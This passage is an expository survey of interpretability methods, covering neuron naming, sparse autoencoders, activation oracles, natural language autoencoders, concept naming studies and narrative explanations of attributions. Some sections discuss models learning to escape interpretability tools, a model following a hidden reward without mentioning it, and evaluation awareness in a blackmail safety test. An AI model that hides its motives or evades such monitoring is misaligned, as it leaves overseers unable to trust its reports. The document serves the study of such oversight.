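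Preventative steering doesn't give the model a detector score to satisfy either, but it can still change what a tool finds, as the weakened refusal vector shows. Reward shaping is safer if a fixed copy of the model calculates the concept scores. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* notes that selecting parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalising a bad reading, but leaves open whether that difference is enough to make it safe.

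### Keeping some tools for testing

Developers can also train with some interpretability tools and keep others for checking the finished model, much as they keep test questions out of the training data. This could work for every design here, including Steerling-8B and CoCoMix. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training. Before release, developers could then examine the model with tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate it at length or models that answer questions about its representations.

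This helps only if the two sets of tools are different enough. Many current tools assume that a model represents each concept as a direction, so a model that learned to avoid that pattern could escape several of them at once. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and is more optimistic about tools that make fewer assumptions. It also calls all such solutions hypothetical until someone has tested them extensively.

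The separation must also hold when a tool is used repeatedly. If a held-back tool detects a problem and the developer retrains the model until the tool no longer detects it, the tool has become part of training. The developer could use the tool's findings to look for the cause in the data, but would then need another unused tool to check the repair.

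## Describing learned representations in natural language

A probe, a feature or a concept score can only explain something to people who know what it represents. Suppose a unit in a lender's model adds 1.3 to the log-odds of refusal, and removing it lowers the log-odds by exactly 1.3. If the developers named the unit "irregular income" but it really responds to certain postcodes, a refused applicant gets the wrong reason even though the figure of 1.3 is correct.

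Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a "semantic card" for people that contains a label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. Measuring how an edit changes the logits tests only the variable, so the cards need separate tests. Swapping the cards of two concepts in a finished model would leave every logit and every contribution unchanged, because the model doesn't use the cards in its computation.

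### Why units are hard to name

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which announced an early attempt to name neurons automatically, gives several reasons why naming them is difficult. A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition, so no short name covers them all. It may also respond to a single thing that people have no word for.

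A description of a unit can cover its inputs, meaning the text that activates it, or its outputs, meaning what it makes more likely. Most automatic methods describe inputs, which may not show what the unit does. For example, a neuron that is active at full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Responds to full stops" is accurate in both cases, but it does not help predict what removing the neuron would do.

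### How a language model names a neuron

The paper behind the announcement, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), has the same title. The researchers used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the method has three steps, the first two of which The Decoder described at the time:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description.
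2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. The software compares the predictions with the real activations. A good description gives predictions that rise and fall with the real values.

Suppose a neuron responds mainly to the word "loan", and GPT-4 has proposed two descriptions. Each description's score is the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

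| | The | bank | raised | the | loan | rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "finance" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.62 |
| Predicted from "loans" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0.98 |

"Finance" is not exactly wrong, but it is too broad, a fault that the researchers also noticed in GPT-4's real descriptions.

In 2023, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored badly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people, but they improved when GPT-4 had to generate possible counterexamples and revise its answer.

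Even the best-scoring descriptions of neurons were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the text that referred to the concept in its description and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. The descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence still had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

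Newer tests often require a yes or no instead of a number for every token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which GPT-4o-mini describes a unit after reading up to 15 passages that activate it. GPT-4o-mini then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the unit, and predicts which ones do. Guessing would score 0.5.

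This takes fewer resources but penalizes broad names less. If two of the 50 inactive passages are about finance, predictions based on the name "finance" are wrong for those two and right for the other 98, a score of 0.98. Distinguishing "finance" from "loans" would require many inactive passages that are about finance but do not mention loans.

### Sparse autoencoders and their random rivals

If single neurons mix several meanings, it may help to look for better units before naming them. One option is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a representation x as follows:

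x ≈ Σ_j z_j · d_j, with every z_j ≥ 0

Here d_j is the vector of feature j, and z_j is how active the feature is. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus λ times the sum of the z_j. The second term pushes most of the z_j to zero.

In the earlier layer with two numbers and three features, "quote" was (1, 0) and "bracket" was (−0.5, 0.87), so the layer held (0.5, 0.87) when both occurred. An autoencoder with those two vectors in its dictionary can rebuild this as 1 × quote + 1 × bracket, with a penalty of 2λ. But if the dictionary also has a single vector at (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder can rebuild the representation from that vector alone, with a penalty of λ. If quotes and brackets often occur together, training may favour this combined feature, even though the model uses two. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder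 has found the model's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial data in which those features are known. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true features, only 3 of the 3,200 in one case. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

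In real language models nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they restricted part of the dictionary or encoder to random values. These are their headline results:

| Test | Trained | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Match between descriptions and activating text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from the features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
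| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

The restricted version that came closest overall started with random vectors, but training could turn each one by up to 37 degrees. This lets a vector of length 1 gain a component of 0.6 in a new direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Autoencoders with completely fixed random vectors did worse on two of the tests, explaining 58% of the variation and scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts. They still detected concepts about as well as trained ones, perhaps because a dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some useful ones by chance.

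Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. For naming, a score of 0.90 means little until we know what a partly random dictionary would score. The same applies to other units named by a language model, including ProtoT's prototypes, for which Yordanov and colleagues did report scores for random sentences.

### Names based on outputs

The word lists for Backpack senses and Steerling-8B concepts describe their effect on the model's output. Such lists need no example texts, but they work best when a vector feeds directly into the output layer, because later layers can change the effect of a unit deep inside a network. They also don't show what activates a unit. A unit that favours first names would have the same word list whether it was active after "Dear" or after "Mr".

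People can also test a description by using it to predict the model's decision. WebWire's *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* (August 2026), a press release from the Canadian research institute Mila, reports such a test for a tool that sorts a model's internal signals into a fixed set of concepts. People saw a word cloud for one concept, without the text or its label, and guessed the model's decision. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from an ordinary clustering method.

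This test is more practical than asking whether a name sounds right, but someone who sees "superb" and "outstanding" can guess that a review was positive without knowing how the model used those words. The researchers also removed concepts from the models, which gives better evidence that the models relied on them. They report that removing one concept lowered accuracy by up to 93%, though the typical drop was smaller.

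### Models that answer questions about representations

Researchers can train a language model to read a whole representation and answer questions about it, rather than giving each unit a fixed name. Earlier systems did this for narrow tasks, such as describing how a model represented its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a more general version, in which the oracle's prompt combines representations from a target model with a question in English. In one test, the oracle had to find a secret word that the target had been trained to hint at but never state. In another, it had to detect that fine-tuning had made the target misaligned.

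It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answer comes from the target's conclusions or only from its input. Suppose we ask whether the target thinks the user is a beginner. The oracle may reconstruct the user's message, "how do I open a file in Python?", from the representation and guess the right answer from that, even if the target never formed a view about the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and tries to improve the oracles with better training conversations and with representations from several layers and positions.

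Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and people seldom know what a representation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together at Anthropic:

1. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model, receives one representation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
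2. The reconstructor, which consists of the target's earlier layers and a small extra step, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The researchers measure success by

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the representations)

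Always guessing the average representation scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each representation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during later training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) bases its critique on these two choices. The verbaliser learns to summarise text first, so a plausible summary may reflect that early training more than the target's computation.

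*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the score compares a description with only one representation at a time. Training does not require the description to rule out other accounts of the same vector. If "the user is Russian" and "the text mentions Russia" lead to equally good reconstructions, the score does not train the verbaliser to prefer the true one.

### How researchers check the answers

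Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the descriptions had relied on such a code, these changes would have made the information unrecoverable. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

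They also edited descriptions to see whether the target's behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to Claude's representation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

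A second edit is more convincing because it did not contain the answer. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

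Evidence can also come from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the verbaliser referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a check that would suit many of these tools. It keeps the list of possible concepts fixed, swaps in a different internal state, and tests whether their ranking changes. If the ranking stayed the same, it would depend on the list rather than the model's state.

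### How verbalisers invent things

The verbaliser often gets details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims did not become rarer with training, while the quality of the verbaliser's writing declined.

Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a single claim was true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, then checking anything important by another method.

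These findings come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, gives the example of a baking recipe described as being about dogs. That description is unlikely to be true of the model's computation, but nobody can rule it out, so the post avoids calling it false.

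The claims people most want to check are often about things nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check this report, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make such a belief more or less likely, for example by making the scenarios more realistic, and the verbaliser's reports changed as they had predicted.

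The method flagged a conversation as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of 50 descriptions. Even a false alarm in one of every 1,000 descriptions would then wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations, so false alarms do not seem common there.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests whether verbalisers reveal things that a model does not report when asked. One task is to identify a writer's native language from an essay in English. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own representations than when it read the essay. This suggests that the descriptions do more than repeat the text. But the verbaliser is also a trained language model and may have made some of the inferences itself.

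A developer may not need a new verbaliser after every small update to a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a verbaliser trained for the original model worked on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss in reconstruction.

### Naming first: the Atlas study

All the methods above name something that a model has already learned. Steerling-8B's known concepts instead had names before training, which tied the model's variables to them. Developers who name concepts first can choose ideas that users care about and use the same names for several models. Researchers can also treat the names as predictions and test them on the finished model. However, the list may lack ideas that the model needs, and a concept's score may carry extra information through leakage. Naming concepts after training can cover whatever the model has learned,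 but researchers often use the same examples to choose a name and to support it.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names on the Atlas list made sense to people. For each concept, they ranked words by

lift = (frequency of the word in text with the concept's label) / (frequency in all text)

If "mortgage" makes up 1% of the words in text labelled "home loans" but only 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100. Nine people saw the high-lift words for 100 concepts and tried to name each group. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent in 17%.

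Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Name | Mean fit |
|---|---|
| Atlas label, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 |
| Name of another concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
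| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

People gave low scores to the other concepts' names, which shows that they did not simply approve any plausible phrase. In direct comparisons, the Atlas label had a 62% chance of beating a human one (95% interval: 58% to 66%). Its advantage was larger for coherent groups of words than for incoherent ones, which suggests that the language model was naming real patterns.

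The comparison does not show that language models are generally better at naming than people. The Atlas model had 50 to 100 tags for each group it named, while people had only the high-lift words. Some concepts were also technical, and the raters may have lacked the right expertise. The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the list, so the study supports the naming method overall but does not show that each name is accurate.

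More importantly, the study did not test Steerling-8B's variables. The words came from text that Atlas had labelled, so the ratings would have been the same if nobody had trained the model. To test the variables, researchers could repeat the study with the words that each concept's vector favours, and again with new passages that activate the concept. For the favoured words, Madsen and colleagues report only the language model's ratings described earlier. Because mid-training rewarded concepts for favouring high-lift words, even a good match on those words would be weak evidence that the right passages activate the concepts.

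### Naming afterwards: Steerling-8B's discovered concepts

Guide Labs names Steerling-8B's unknown concepts, which it also calls discovered concepts, based on the words their vectors favour. Some of these concepts represent typing errors or numbers written out as words.

Guide Labs compared the discovered concepts with the known ones by computing a coherence score from the model's representations. Most known concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45, and most discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model then rated how clear each concept was on a scale from 0 to 10, and both groups clustered around 7 to 8. Guide Labs infers that the discovered concepts may be just as clear, but the language model might instead rate nearly any group of words generously. Ratings of random vectors from Steerling-8B itself would help distinguish these explanations, but Guide Labs does not report any.

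Its announcement shows word lists for random neurons in other models, which look like noise. Single neurons are a weak baseline, and a comparison with sparse autoencoder features would be more informative. The announcement also includes a game in which readers match five names to five lists of words, but names as different as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography" make this easy. The Atlas study was harder because it included the names of similar concepts. Nobody has published such a study for the discovered concepts.

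### Training units to match their labels

*A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, a forum post inspired by OpenAI's method for measuring how well a neuron matches its description, suggests training the network to improve that match. A language model would name the units in one layer of a partly trained network and predict how active each should be, given its name. Training would then push the units towards those predictions. The developer would freeze that layer, retrain the rest of the network on its original task, and move on to the next layer.

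Freezing a layer prevents further training on next-token prediction from changing what its units mean, which was a problem for jointly trained concept bottlenecks. Small differences between a unit's actual and predicted activations could still leak information to later layers.

The post calls the idea "extremely speculative" and reports no experiment. According to the post, performance would probably suffer, and adding some unnamed units could limit the damage. Those units would create a side channel like those in earlier designs. The method could also require an enormous amount of computation, since predicting the activations of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons on just one million tokens would take about 307 billion predictions.

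One commenter objected that a label can correlate well with a neuron's activity without explaining what the neuron does. This is the full-stop problem again, and training a unit to match a description of its inputs would not solve it. The proposal would probably also need a training target for the unit's effects, such as Steerling-8B's reward for favouring words typical of a concept.

### Turning attributions into prose

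Even with accurate names, most people would struggle to read a list of contributions. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, a study from April, distinguish descriptions, which list the factors, from narratives, which connect them. One of their examples explains a credit decision with SHAP, a post-hoc tool that divides a prediction among the inputs. Positive numbers push towards bad credit risk:

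| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Credit amount of 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age 22 | −0.12 |
| Rented home | −0.04 |
| Loan for a car | −0.03 |
| Female | −0.03 |

The description repeats these numbers in sentences. It begins with the loan amount as a reason for concern, then presents the applicant's age as the strongest factor in their favour, and the smaller factors as enough to move the decision to good credit risk. The sentences are easier to follow than the numbers, particularly for someone who doesn't know what a minus sign means here. Even experts can easily confuse the directions, since the paper's own caption wrongly calls this a high-risk prediction.

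Cedro and Martens argue that a good narrative has a continuous structure, links causes to effects, reads fluently and uses varied vocabulary. They propose seven automatic measures of these qualities. One of them shuffles the sentences and computes

(perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / (perplexity in order)

If perplexity rises from 20 to 26, the score is 0.3. A list of separate facts should score lower, because its order hardly matters. Empty, repetitive text can do as well as a real explanation on standard measures such as perplexity alone.

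These measures concern how the text reads, so a narrative that reversed the effect of age could score just as well as an accurate one. The narrative form can also introduce errors. In the example, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, but SHAP's contributions are terms in a sum and have no order. A writer who wants to link causes to effects may also be tempted to explain why being 22 helped, although the reason can't be found in the numbers.

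Language models are especially likely to add such details. Cedro and Martens note that fixed templates are easier to control but produce stiff text, while language models write more naturally but sometimes hallucinate. They also cite earlier work on checking whether a text preserves the sign, rank and size of each contribution. A lender could run that check on every letter before sending it, and remove any reason that does not appear in the original attribution.
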